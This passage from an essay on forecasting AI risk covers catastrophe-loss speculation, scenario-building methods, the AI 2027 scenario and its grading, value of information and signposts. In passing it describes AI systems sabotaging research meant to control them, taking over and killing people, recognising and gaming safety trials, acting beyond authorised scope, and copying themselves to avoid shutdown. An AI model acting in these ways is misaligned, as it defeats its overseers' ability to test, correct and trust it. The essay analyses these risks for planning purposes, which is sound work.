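If λ is 0.02 a year and ξ is $50 billion, the speculative estimate is $1 billion a year. An analyst with π = 0.3 estimates only $0.3 billion. She also understates how much losses vary. If the cost of a single catastrophe has a standard deviation of $50 billion, the standard deviation of annual losses is $10 billion on the speculative estimate and about $5.5 billion on hers.

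Carpenter and colleagues allow that she may improve as she hears more. If π rose to 0.8, the gap would shrink to $0.2 billion, so organised speculation is worth most at the start.

However, the formula only compares two estimates, and both could be wrong. Suppose the true rate is 0.002 a year, a tenth of what the underwriters thought. The true expected loss is then $0.1 billion. The speculative estimate is $0.9 billion too high, while the other analyst's is only $0.2 billion too high, so being less attentive made her estimate more accurate. Carpenter and colleagues say that even biased speculation is better than none if it keeps producing new scenarios. It does add possibilities to the list, but this example shows that it can also make the estimated loss less accurate.

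They do consider errors in the estimated losses, and assume that these errors average zero and are unrelated to the size of the true loss. Under that assumption, mistakes make the estimate less precise without pushing it up or down. But if every underwriter uses the same faulty damage model, more rounds will repeat the mistake. Errors about how often an event happens may be worse, because insurers can inspect the buildings downwind of a bomb but have no comparable way to check whether an unprecedented attack has a yearly chance of 1 in 50 or 1 in 500.

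The events must not overlap either. If the agency files five versions of the same attack as separate risks, a $1 billion estimate becomes $5 billion. The model also treats catastrophes as independent, although Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that attacks may cluster after someone discovers a new weakness, and that damage to power grids and transport can spread to financial markets. They think the case for speculation still holds despite these complications. A more awkward problem is that an AI system with harmful aims might read the published stories and choose a method that nobody had imagined. The researchers suggest keeping some stories secret, but then fewer people could check them.

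### Exaggerated fears and false completeness

Organised speculation could also frighten people into bad decisions. Suppose a regulator will ban an AI system if its expected harm exceeds $20 billion a year, and a storyteller describes a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion. If alarmed underwriters put the catastrophe's probability at 1 per cent a year, the expected annual loss is $100 billion and the regulator bans the system, but if calmer underwriters put it at 1 in 100,000, the expected loss is $0.1 billion and the regulator allows it.

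Carpenter and colleagues accept that when the storytellers and underwriters are both too anxious, an analyst who ignores the story avoids the error. With π = 0.3, she has a 70 per cent chance of ignoring it. They expect such false alarms to be more common in early rounds, when there are few other estimates to dilute a bad one. Their main protection is to keep the two groups apart, so that underwriters can treat a story sceptically and give it a low probability. Here Carpenter and colleagues assume that the underwriters' errors about frequency shrink as the imagined calamity grows, but they do not explain how the underwriters manage this.

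The psychological evidence gives some reason for doubt. Slovic and colleagues report that seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before the clay beneath it failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50 per cent chance of containing the answer, and none of the ranges did. Separating storytellers from underwriters also doesn't stop a story from affecting its readers. Slovic and colleagues warn that merely discussing an unlikely hazard can make it easier to imagine, and so seem more probable. They cite the scientists who drew attention to remote risks from genetically altered organisms in the 1970s and soon regretted it, because many people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical. An agency could ask some underwriters to estimate the frequency of a broad class of attack before reading the story, and compare their answers with those of underwriters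 who had already read it.

The opposite mistake is to think that enough speculation has covered every possibility. In a footnote, Carpenter and colleagues concede that analysts who know they have speculated may underestimate the risks they still haven't imagined, while someone who has never tried may assume those risks are very large. Their published figure includes only the risks of observed and imagined catastrophes, so a reader who takes it for the total risk is assuming that unimagined catastrophes add none.

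Printing a line for "other" beneath the total might not be enough, since the students had such a line and still underestimated it. Beside it, the operator could also print some failures that the designers of earlier systems didn't foresee, such as the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear power station in Alabama, which damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their control cables ran too close together.

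## Building scenarios and judging how far to believe them

A risk register lists failures one at a time, but a large accident usually takes several events in a row. The joint blackout that worries the operator's engineer would need a storm, two agents reacting to each other, and contracts that let both agents act without waiting for a person. People write scenarios to work out how one such event could lead to the next.

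Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, used scenarios in the 1950s to think about nuclear war. No two nuclear powers had ever fought, so he had no records to consult. In 1967 he and Anthony Wiener defined a scenario as a hypothetical sequence of events constructed to focus attention on causes and decision points. In the early 1970s Pierre Wack brought the method to the oil company Shell, where his planning group described several futures, including one in which oil-producing states restricted supply and another in which growth continued without a crisis. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026), a proposal to automate scenario building, reports that Shell's leaders had already thought through the disruption when the embargo of 1973 came.

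Planners usually want each scenario to be possible, free of contradictions, relevant to the decision and at odds with what the organisation expects. They also want the scenarios in a set to differ in more than detail. They don't usually require any scenario to be likely.

### Two axes

The most familiar method fits into a single workshop:

1. State the decision, here whether agents may give switching commands.
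2. List the forces that could affect it.
3. Pick the two that are most important and most uncertain.
4. Draw them as axes that cross, which gives four corners.
5. Write a short story for each corner.
6. Check how the decision would turn out in each story.

Suppose the board builds four scenarios from two uncertainties, the agents' skill and the law. In the two scenarios where the law lets agents act alone, a contract that allows them only to recommend will make customers wait longer after every storm if agents become better than engineers, but will protect the network if agents stay unreliable. Four scenarios are easy to remember, and a board can compare them in an afternoon.

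However, anything that isn't on an axis tends to stay the same in all four stories. If nobody at the workshop mentions the neighbouring operator, its engineers will still switch by hand in every story, and the joint blackout will never come up.

### Checking combinations in pairs

Morphological analysis allows for more than two variables. The board might use these five, with three values each:

| Variable | Values |
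|---|---|
| Who switches the operator's lines | Engineers; an agent with an engineer's approval; an agent alone |
| Who switches the neighbour's lines | Engineers; an agent with an engineer's approval; an agent alone |
| Law on agents acting alone | Banned; licensed; unrestricted |
| Agents' skill at switching | Worse than engineers; equal; better |
| Worst failure an agent has caused | None; a local outage; a regional blackout |

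Five variables with three values each give 3⁵ = 243 combinations, many of which make no sense. Instead of reading them all, the board can check which pairs of values are compatible. The five variables form ten pairs, each with nine pairs of values, so there are 90 pairs of values to check. Ruling out one removes 27 combinations, because the other three variables can take any of their values. Checking pairs avoids more work as the number of variables grows. Nine variables with three values each give 19,683 combinations but only 324 pairs of values.

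Suppose the board decides that neither operator would let an agent switch alone if the law banned it, if agents were worse than engineers, or if an agent had already caused a regional blackout. That rules out six pairs. The board also rules out a regional blackout followed by no legal restriction, because it expects politicians to react. Removing every combination that contains at least one of these seven pairs leaves 136. The board would then sort those into a few groups and write a story for each.

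None of the seven is strictly impossible. An operator short of money might well let a cheap agent switch alone even if the agent was worse than an engineer. Allowing for this on both networks brings back 20 combinations, including some of the most dangerous. Someone who saw only the finished stories would not know that the board had considered them.

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, used this method for *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, a set of scenarios it completed in April 2025. Its team started with 25 variables and kept nine, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times as fast. Each could be true or false, which gives 512 combinations. The team judged that the United States and China would not be in an escalating race without automated AI research, which alone ruled out 128 combinations.

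It also checked some values three at a time, because three values can clash even if any two of them are compatible. For example, one developer might be a year ahead of all its rivals while the United States was less than a year ahead of China, for instance if the leading developer was an international consortium. The team assumed that this combination would require an international agreement.

The team merged what was left into about ten scenarios, then revised them with help from experts. It left out a future in which powerful open models exist but nobody misuses them on a large scale. The team explained that it did this because misuse mattered more to policymakers and it wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable, not because it thought this future was unlikely. It also gave no likelihoods. These are reasonable choices for a planning exercise, but a reader who doesn't know about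 them could easily conclude that open models nearly always lead to disaster.

### Selecting for different endings

A combination of values describes an outcome but not the events that lead to it, which Abdelwahed and colleagues want a program to supply. An analyst tells the program who the actors are, what they want, and what each can do and when. The analyst also chooses the drivers, which are the facts whose final values distinguish one future from another, and sets a maximum number of events. The program discards sequences in which actors act without reason, events are unrelated, the analyst's concerns are unaffected, or the ending is what the organisation expected. It then returns one story for each ending, without ranking them by likelihood.

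In a simplified version of Shell's exercise, the drivers are whether the oil cartel holds together and whether war breaks out. With at most three events, the basic rules allow 14 sequences, including one in which nothing happens, but only two pass all the tests. In one, war breaks out, the United States resupplies Israel and the cartel imposes an embargo. In the other, the cartel splits and the economy grows.

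Abdelwahed and colleagues also gave the program the state of relations among six countries on 1 January 2021 and allowed it five events. It found eight possible endings, and five of the 15 pairs of countries were at war in at least one of them. By January 2026 three of those five pairs had fought: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States. None of the other ten had. Five pairs picked at random would include all three wars only about 2 per cent of the time. But these rivalries were already well known in 2021, and the researchers wrote in 2026, knowing which wars had happened.

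Some of the stories predicted the right outcome but got the causes wrong. In the program's account of the war in Ukraine, Ukraine asks Iran for support and then threatens Russia, which masses its forces and attacks. The story would have helped someone prepare for a war, but not someone who waited for the appeal to Iran as a warning. In a separate test on shipping, the program predicted that ships might divert from the Panama Canal because of a blockage, when the actual cause was a drought. The shipping company Maersk then moved cargo across Panama by rail, which the model didn't include.

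Selecting scenarios with different endings keeps planners from writing five versions of the same war, but it can't add an event that nobody put in the model. A low limit on the number of events also rules out some endings. For example, the Russia–Ukraine and Iran–US wars overlapped in June 2025, but the program needed seven events to produce both at once.

### Letting people play the parts

In a role-play game, people other than the author choose what happens next. One player could run the operator, another the neighbouring network, a third the regulator and a fourth the company that sells the agents. An umpire announces a storm, and each player writes an order without seeing the others'. The player running the company might install an update on the day of the storm to meet a sales deadline, which an engineer writing alone might never have considered. The umpire decides what follows from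 the four orders, and the next round starts from there. Afterwards the players discuss where one of them could have prevented the blackout.

*Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) surveys methods for thinking about the future of AI, from novels to expert polls. Avin thinks workshops, scenarios and role-plays are perhaps the most promising. He has a stake in this conclusion, because the survey led to *Intelligence Rising*, a game about the development of AI. He also says that such exercises need to be realistic and draw on data, and that no existing tool can reliably predict the future of AI.

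Games are better at showing how people might react than how machines will. If the umpire decides that two agents disturb each other, the players learn nothing about whether real agents would. Each game also follows only one possible course of events, and players who risk nothing may be bolder than real managers. A player in the part of a superintelligent agent can make only the moves a person can think of, which is the same problem that stopped Vinge from writing about a superhuman character.

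### Why detail convinces

Another method is to write one long story. The author starts from the present, decides what happens next, gives it a date and figures, and asks how everyone involved would respond. When a later event doesn't fit, the author goes back and changes an earlier one. Kokotajlo used this method for his 2021 predictions in *What 2026 Looks Like*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* lists some of his misses. He predicted that AI would beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but this happened in 2022. He also predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda that never materialised.

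An author who has to describe every month of a scenario will notice gaps that a summary would hide. But every added event is another chance to be wrong. If a story has ten steps, and each is 80 per cent likely given the ones before it, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. If each step is 90 per cent likely, the chance is about 35 per cent. Each step would have to be about 93 per cent likely for the whole story to have an even chance of happening.

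That 11 per cent applies only to that exact sequence. A joint blackout might happen in many other ways. If there were 20 such sequences, each with a 2 per cent chance, and no two could happen together, the chance of a joint blackout would be 40 per cent. So a critic can't dismiss an outcome just by multiplying the probabilities of the steps in one story that leads to it.

Readers tend to find a scenario more likely when it has more detail, though adding detail can't make it more likely. In 1983 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described an experiment with 115 professional forecasters at a congress in Istanbul the year before. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. The second event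 can't be more likely than the first, because it includes it. But the geometric mean of the estimates was 0.47 per cent for the invasion and suspension together, and 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone. Similarly, forecasters put the chance of a 30 per cent drop in American oil consumption at 0.22 per cent, but at 0.36 per cent when the question added a dramatic rise in oil prices.

Psychologists call this the conjunction effect. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to picture. Each forecaster saw only one version, so none of them contradicted themselves. People who read a scenario also usually see only one version, the detailed story without the bare claim.

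Imagining an event can make it seem more likely. In a study published in 1978, John Carroll asked people shortly before the 1976 presidential election to imagine either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter winning. They tended to think the candidate they had imagined winning was more likely to win. In a second experiment, people who imagined a good season for a college football team were more likely to expect the team to be invited to a major end-of-season game than people who imagined a bad season.

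Reading several scenarios may have a different effect. In 1993 Paul Schoemaker reported experiments in which business students gave ranges for uncertain quantities and then worked with multiple scenarios. Their ranges tended to widen, which is usually an improvement because people's ranges are generally too narrow. Together, these studies suggest that a board should be more wary of one vivid story than of several conflicting ones.

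### AI 2027

The best-known detailed scenario about AI is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose systems become good at programming and then at AI research. By early 2026, OpenBrain improves its AI software 1.5 times as fast as it would without their help. In 2027 China steals OpenBrain's leading model, and within about a year AI goes from automating programming to outperforming the best people at every mental task. Staff find signs that the systems are sabotaging research meant to keep them under control, and the evidence leaks to the press. A committee of officials and executives then votes on whether to slow down.

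The story has two endings. If the company keeps racing, AI systems with their own goals gradually take charge, and in 2030 they kill nearly everyone with a biological weapon. If it slows down and adopts a safer design, people survive. The authors considered the race ending more likely.

Eli Lifland said in episode 50 of Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP (2026) that he and his co-authors tried to make the story as plausible as they could at that level of detail. On the main points, such as when AI would surpass people, they wrote roughly what they thought most likely, though by publication Kokotajlo's own median date had slipped somewhat past 2027. They then had to choose details that they knew were improbable. Lifland recalled giving a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent to the particular goals that the systems end up with.

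He also pointed out that a story made up of only the most likely events would be too normal. Suppose something very strange has a 3 per cent chance of happening each month. It would never appear in such a story, but the chance that it happens at least once in two years is about 52 per cent. Lifland thought that *AI 2027* probably still had too few strange events, though adding more would have given critics more to object to.

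While writing the second ending, the authors tried to describe a future in which people paused for much longer than a few months to make AI safe, but they couldn't find a version of world politics that seemed realistic and allowed it. This is some evidence that such a pause would be hard, although another team might have succeeded.

### What critics said

Saffron Huang, who works on the effects of AI on society, objects to the story's form. In Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, she says the narrative is so smooth that readers can't tell which claims the authors stand behind or what research supports each one. In the story, the United States, China and the public each behave like a single person, and the fate of humanity depends on whether a committee votes six to four or four to six. She also thinks a confident forecast makes people feel that the future will happen to them,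 especially when the authors advertise their forecasting records. Nordmann has a similar complaint about an "if" that becomes a "will".

According to Huang, Kokotajlo replied that the authors didn't want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy but doubted they had that much influence. They planned to make recommendations later, because these would make more sense once people understood where things were heading by default. AI Futures Project published those recommendations as *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026, fifteen months after the story. Lifland told Filan that the authors had included the second ending partly to avoid seeming more certain of disaster than they were.

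Huang's point about the evidence is the stronger one. Lifland told Filan that the forecasts of computing power came early and went straight into the story, but the detailed forecasts of when AI would automate programming came later. Moving the story to 2028 would have taken a lot of work, so those later forecasts mostly explained the authors' reasoning rather than setting the date. Scott Alexander, a popular blogger, also rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging. Neither fact makes the story wrong, but readers who find it convincing should ask how much of that is due to the writing.

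In June 2025 another critic, a physicist who writes as titotal, objected to one version of the model behind the date. In that version, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings take 4.5/(1 − 0.9) = 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite on the same date whether it starts at a minute or a day. The forecasters replied that something like this has to happen if AI will eventually handle tasks of any length. That may be right, but it doesn't support the figure of 10 per cent. With 5 per cent, the horizon would take 90 months to become infinite.

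In August 2026 AI Futures Project conceded that forecasting from time horizons had "huge weaknesses", because nobody knows which horizon would mean that AI can replace programmers, or whether any finite horizon would. Lifland had never fully trusted the old model, which predicted superhuman programming in December 2028. He had moved his own median to 2030 to allow for unknown mistakes.

### How the authors graded it

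The dates and figures do allow readers to check the story. In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared it with what had happened:

| Prediction | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
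| Lead of the top US company over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

Overall, the authors estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the story's pace. At that rate, an event the story places 24 months after publication would happen after about 37 months. They judged most of the predictions without numbers to be on schedule, but those are easier to grade generously.

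The authors got 65 per cent by first averaging within categories, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. If each prediction counts equally, the mean is 75 per cent and the median 84. One grade also depended on which version of the forecast they used. Time horizons had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of their model, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown in a graph they had published that contained an error.

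The score for AI's help with research was low for a different reason. In a reply on Second Thoughts, one of the authors explained that they had mostly changed their minds about how much AI was helping at the start. If AI was helping less than they had thought, the score would be low even if that help then grew at exactly the predicted rate.

In August 2026 the authors raised the estimate to between 70 and 90 per cent, and Kokotajlo used a figure of about 75. They calculated that at that pace AI could replace a leading company's programmers in mid-2027. But they had also dropped older predictions, including those for the mid-2025 test scores, which had lagged badly, so the rise from 65 to 75 doesn't by itself show that AI had sped up. They judged that China had not yet merged its AI projects, as the story had predicted it would, and that their largest error was about how much the public would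 care about AI. They had published no later grading by late November 2026.

These grades cover the early and least dramatic part of the story. A correct prediction of OpenAI's revenue is weak evidence about whether AI systems will hide their goals in 2027. A commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* made the related point that people can grade test scores but have no comparable way to grade a claim that a model is safely aligned. Grading by pace can also protect a story from being judged wrong, since any event that hasn't happened can be called late. Huang's interviewer at Reboot had already guessed that after a failed prediction the authors would say the general trend still held.

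Comparing the story with a rival forecast is a stricter test. *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a reader's response to the story, predicts that by the end of 2027 nothing particularly scary will have happened and AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself. The two accounts can't both be right about 2027, though people could disagree about what counts as "scary" or "meaningfully" improving.

### Whether scenarios improve decisions

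The usual evidence that scenario planning works is a single case, Shell's success, which people remember because the embargo happened. They would not remember a company that spent the same years rehearsing a crisis that never came.

Planners hope that scenarios will counter tunnel vision and anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first idea or figure one hears. Abdelwahed and colleagues call the evidence mixed, citing Kathya Cordova-Pozo and Etiënne Rouwette's 2023 review of earlier reviews. Some experiments are encouraging. Schoemaker's students became less overconfident, and in 2013 Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf found that scenario planning made management students less swayed by how a choice was worded. But students doing a short exercise have little in common with a board that will live with its contract for fifteen years. Comparisons between companies have another weakness,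 because a firm that can afford a planning department may do better for other reasons.

Even a good experiment would need many decisions. Suppose half of all decisions turn out well without scenarios and 60 per cent do with them. Researchers would need about 385 decisions in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. For contracts like the operator's, they would also have to wait years to learn how each decision turned out.

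The operator could run a smaller test now by putting 20 weaknesses into a draft contract and asking two groups of engineers to find them. One group would work through scenarios first, while the other spent the same time rereading the draft. If the scenario group had more time, the operator couldn't tell whether the scenarios or the extra time had helped.

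## Finding the unknowns that would change a decision

After its workshops, the grid operator's board might have fifty open questions about future agents, such as whether they will become better than engineers at switching, and whether the neighbouring operator or hackers will use them. The board can investigate only a few of these before it signs the contract, and the most alarming may not be the most useful to answer.

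An unknown is a decision-relevant variable if at least one of its plausible values would change which option is best. Many important unknowns don't meet this definition. A long recession would hurt the operator badly, but if it would do the same damage under every version of the contract, even a perfect forecast of it wouldn't help the board choose a version.

### What an answer is worth

In this invented example, the board can give agents full access to the switches, staged access, or no access. Staged access starts with a few lines that engineers can quickly take back. With no access, agents only make recommendations. The main unknown is whether agents will stay in scope, meaning that they use only the switches the operator has authorised for the task. The table shows payoffs over the whole contract, relative to no access, in units of £100,000.

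| | Always in scope | Mostly | Seldom | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | |
| Full access | 100 | −50 | −400 | 5 |
| Staged access | 60 | 20 | −60 | 36 |
| No access | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To get an expected payoff, the board multiplies each payoff by its probability and adds the results. For staged access this gives 0.6 × 60 + 0.3 × 20 − 0.1 × 60 = 36, the highest of the three.

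If the board could learn how agents will behave before choosing, it would give full access to agents that always stay in scope, staged access to those that mostly do, and no access to the rest. Its expected payoff would then be 0.6 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.1 × 0 = 66. Subtracting 36, the best expected payoff of choosing now, gives the value of perfect information, which is 30, or £3 million. No study of this question is worth more than that to the board.

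Real studies are less reliable. Suppose the supplier offers a trial. Agents that always stay in scope always pass it, those that mostly do pass half the time, and those that seldom do pass one time in ten. The board would give full access after a pass and none after a failure. Its expected payoff would be 0.6 × 100 − 0.15 × 50 − 0.01 × 400 = 48.5, so the trial is worth 12.5, or £1.25 million. But if agents that seldom stay in scope can recognise the trial and always pass it, as Volkswagen's cars did with their emissions test, staged access is best after either result, so the trial is worth nothing.

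Board members may also disagree about the probabilities. Suppose they keep the odds of the first two cases at two to one and let *p* be the probability that agents seldom stay in scope. The expected payoff of full access is then 50 − 450*p*, and that of staged access is about 46.7 − 106.7*p*. Staged access is best whenever *p* is between about 1 and 44 per cent, so a member who says 5 per cent and one who says 40 should make the same choice. Research on agents could still change that choice if it showed which kind of agent the operator will get, but not if it only raised *p* from 10 to 30 per cent.

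A variable that shifts every payoff equally has no information value for this decision. If a new levy cost the operator 200 points whatever it chose, the three expected payoffs would fall to −195, −164 and −200, and staged access would still be best by the same margin. The levy might matter for other decisions, such as how much to borrow. It could also matter for this one if it brought the operator close to bankruptcy, because the board would then give a large loss more weight than it gets in the expected payoffs.

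### Considerations that reverse a choice

In a 2014 talk, Bostrom used the term "crucial consideration" for an idea or argument that would overturn people's conclusions about what to do, rather than just adjust them. In one of his examples, about whether to vote, each new consideration reverses the previous conclusion. The first reason to vote is to help the better candidate win. However, one vote is very unlikely to decide the election, so the time may be better spent on something else. But the winner's policies will affect millions of people, so even a tiny chance of deciding the election may be worth an hour.

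The same can happen to the board. An engineer says that an intruder who took over an agent with any authority over the switches could cause a blackout. The board puts the chance at one in ten over the contract and the loss at 400 points, so full and staged access each lose an expected 40 points. Staged access falls to −4, and no access becomes best. This loss is much smaller than the levy but reverses the choice because it affects only two of the three options. Then another engineer says that tired crews approve almost anything an agent recommends at three in the morning, so an intruder could cause the same blackout through recommendations. If she is right, no access also loses 40 points, and staged access is best again.

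Bostrom concluded that people who have recently discovered several crucial considerations have probably not found them all. The board can reduce the risk of missing one by asking one engineer to make the best case for each option it is about to reject. It also has to stop searching at some point, because the supplier will end maintenance of the old software.

### Choosing questions for forecasters

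Forecasters have a similar problem, because they could spend their time on any of thousands of questions. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tested a way to choose. Their ultimate question was whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100, which they defined as reducing the population below 5,000. The study had five stages:

1. The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk, and three superforecasters, for about an hour each.
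2. Each interviewee estimated the probability of extinction, then named plausible earlier events that would change the estimate substantially. Arranged by date, these events form a conditional tree, a diagram of how the probability changes along each path.
3. The researchers turned the events into 75 questions with precise rules for deciding the answers.
4. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, and the researchers used these quick forecasts to choose a shorter list.
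5. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question, estimating how likely the event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened.

The researchers scored each question by the share of uncertainty about extinction that its answer would remove on average. For example, if an event has a 10 per cent chance of happening and would raise a forecast of extinction from 1 to 5 per cent, learning whether it happens removes about 9 per cent of the uncertainty, as measured by entropy, the standard measure.

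For comparison, the superforecasters also rated ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 interview questions in the comparison scored higher than all ten. Among questions that would resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the website questions. The best question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and meet an ineffectual response. It scored 6.3 per cent, against 0.28 per cent for the best website question, so even its answer would leave most of the uncertainty unresolved.

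The sample was very small, and opinions varied so much that for every question at least one person would have learned little or nothing from the answer. The quick screening was also unreliable. As a check, the researchers randomly picked one of the low-scoring questions, about AI systems making purchases on their own, and kept it on the shorter list. When a group of experts rated that list, the question came second among those resolving by 2030.

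The score that McCaslin and colleagues call "value of information" measures an expected change in belief, whereas the board's £3 million measures an expected gain from choosing better. Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab*, a page of data and code from another study, gives the example of Eve, who sees a 3 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe and a 15 per cent chance of a cyberattack that kills or injures at least 100 people before 2030. If her 3 per cent would stay the same after such an attack, asking whether one will happen has no value for her forecast, however terrible the attack would be.

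An answer can also change beliefs without changing a choice. In the board's table, learning whether agents belong in the "mostly" column would remove a lot of uncertainty, but staged access would be best either way, so the answer is worth nothing on its own. Learning only whether they belong in the "seldom" column is worth 9 points. Together, the two answers would identify the column and be worth all 30 points. Anyone who screens questions one at a time can therefore discard a question that would be valuable in combination with another. The superforecasters considered all 16 combinations of answers to four leading questions, but only after the screening.

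### Why two groups stayed apart

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a search for the questions behind a disagreement. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 people sceptical about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts concerned about it. Over eight weeks, the participants read, debated and looked for cruxes, which in this study were mostly questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would most change their forecasts of an existential catastrophe by 2100.

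The sceptics' median forecast went from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's from 25 to 20 per cent. In expectation, resolving one of the best cruxes would close only about 5 per cent of the remaining gap, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points for the median pair. This is less surprising given that a consistent forecaster's estimate already averages the estimates she expects to hold later, as in Steele and Stefánsson's Awareness Reflection. A sceptic at 0.12 per cent can therefore see at most a 0.6 per cent chance of learning something that would raise her forecast to 20 per cent.

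One strong crux for both the concerned group and the sceptics was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI system could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities were weak cruxes, although people often argue about them. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at nearly all mental work by 2100, with median forecasts of 90 and 88 per cent, but they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

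One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued that an elaborate argument that fails to persuade people with excellent forecasting records is probably not good enough. Another suggested that the concerned group needs longer arguments because it predicts a break with history, while sceptics can point to the past. Both readers may be right, but the lack of agreement between the two groups is weak evidence about AI. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, only about 34 per cent of scholars who had worked with their opponents clearly reported that anyone's beliefs had changed, and another 41 per cent said it was complicated.

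People who disagree about a forecast may still agree on what to do. If one board member puts the chance of badly behaved agents at 2 per cent and another puts it at 40 per cent, but both would choose staged access, settling their disagreement wouldn't change their decision about the contract.

### Three disputes about advanced AI

Sarma and colleagues identify three disputes behind the differing forecasts of advanced AI. One is whether developers can reach general intelligence by giving today's methods more computing power and data. Both sides expect benchmark scores to keep rising, so another high score does little to settle it. The RAND report suggests watching whether models from training runs that cost $10 billion or more can handle unfamiliar problems, reason about cause and effect, and complete long, multi-step tasks. It also cites an estimate that developers will use up the stock of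 high-quality public text between 2026 and 2032. If progress continued despite that shortage, one argument for a plateau would be weaker.

The AI Futures Project disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about diffusion, meaning how quickly such systems would change the economy. Both sides restate their positions in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Present evidence fits both views. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, but in a METR trial with early-2025 tools, experienced programmers worked 19 per cent more slowly with AI while believing it had made them 20 per cent faster. Small early gains could mean diffusion will stay slow, or that a rapid change has only begun. Sarma and colleagues therefore doubt that more evidence of this kind will gradually resolve the dispute.

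Researchers still disagree about takeoff, the speed at which AI improves after it matches people at key mental tasks. Some expect gradual improvement that outsiders can see, with AI speeding up research slightly, then modestly, then dramatically. Others think AI could make years of progress in months or weeks, perhaps inside a company before the company releases anything. A third group expects bottlenecks like those Thorstad describes, which might put a decade or more between fully automated AI research and superintelligence.

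Some of these disputes matter more than others for the switching contract. The operator decides how fast to adopt agents on its own network, so the diffusion dispute matters mainly for predicting what neighbours and hackers will use. If capability stalls and nobody ever builds an agent worth using, the options will hardly differ, so the board loses little by assuming that someone will build one. The takeoff dispute is more relevant, because if a supplier replaced its agent with a much more capable one every month, a year of good behaviour by earlier versions would be poor evidence about the latest.

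### Testing a signpost

A signpost is an observable measure, chosen in advance, that prompts people to reconsider a plan when it passes a stated level. Sarma and colleagues suggest revising assumptions about longer timelines if AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or if AI has substantially automated more than 50 per cent of AI research. They also warn against "trip wires" that set off an automatic response. AI systems have already passed professional exams and beaten benchmarks that their designers expected to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy much. Signposts are compatible with this warning if passing the level leads to a review rather than an automatic response. To keep the review from becoming a formality, the board could list beforehand the clauses it would reconsider.

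In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. That is about halfway to the 50 per cent in the signpost for AI research, but the two figures measure different things. Anthropic's figure covers one company, and Claude led the work under human supervision, which may not count as substantial automation. Anthropic also used its own models to rate the work. To check the figure, an outsider would have to see how the company classified the work, and most of that information is private.

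The share can also rise without AI taking over anyone's job. Suppose AI leads 26 of a laboratory's 100 research tasks. If AI then makes small experiments so cheap that the laboratory adds another 50, all led by AI, the share rises to 76 out of 150, or 51 per cent. This passes the signpost, although people still lead the same 74 tasks.

The takeoff dispute is about how much research produces, but even an accurate share measures only what goes into it. Sarma and colleagues note that more automation may be necessary just to keep progress at its present pace. IFP, an American think tank, finds empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but says that how much acceleration will follow is less well understood. Suppose the share has a 90 per cent chance of passing half by the end of 2027 if progress is about to accelerate sharply, and a 70 per cent chance if bottlenecks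 will hold it back. Seeing the share pass half would then move even odds to only about 1.3 to 1 in favour of sharp acceleration.

Even so, the share has risen fast enough to justify frequent checks. If it kept rising in a straight line, it would reach 50 per cent around February 2027. If instead the ratio of AI-led work to other work kept growing at the same percentage rate, the share would reach 50 per cent in October 2026. A board that reviewed the figure once a year could miss the rise from almost nothing to half.

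A better signpost for the operator would be how often agents touch a switch outside their assignment during trials on its own network. The operator could reconsider staged access if the count passed a level it had set beforehand. The count would be direct evidence about the variable in the payoff table, provided the agents couldn't tell the trials from real work.

### Signposts that arrive too late

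A signpost can be very informative and still come too late. In the conditional trees study, the highest-scoring question was about AI causing large-scale deaths. The second-highest was about, among other things, whether AI systems would freeze assets affecting at least 1 per cent of a country's population for more than a year. On average, the superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk would rise about thirteenfold if that happened, but the harm would already be under way.

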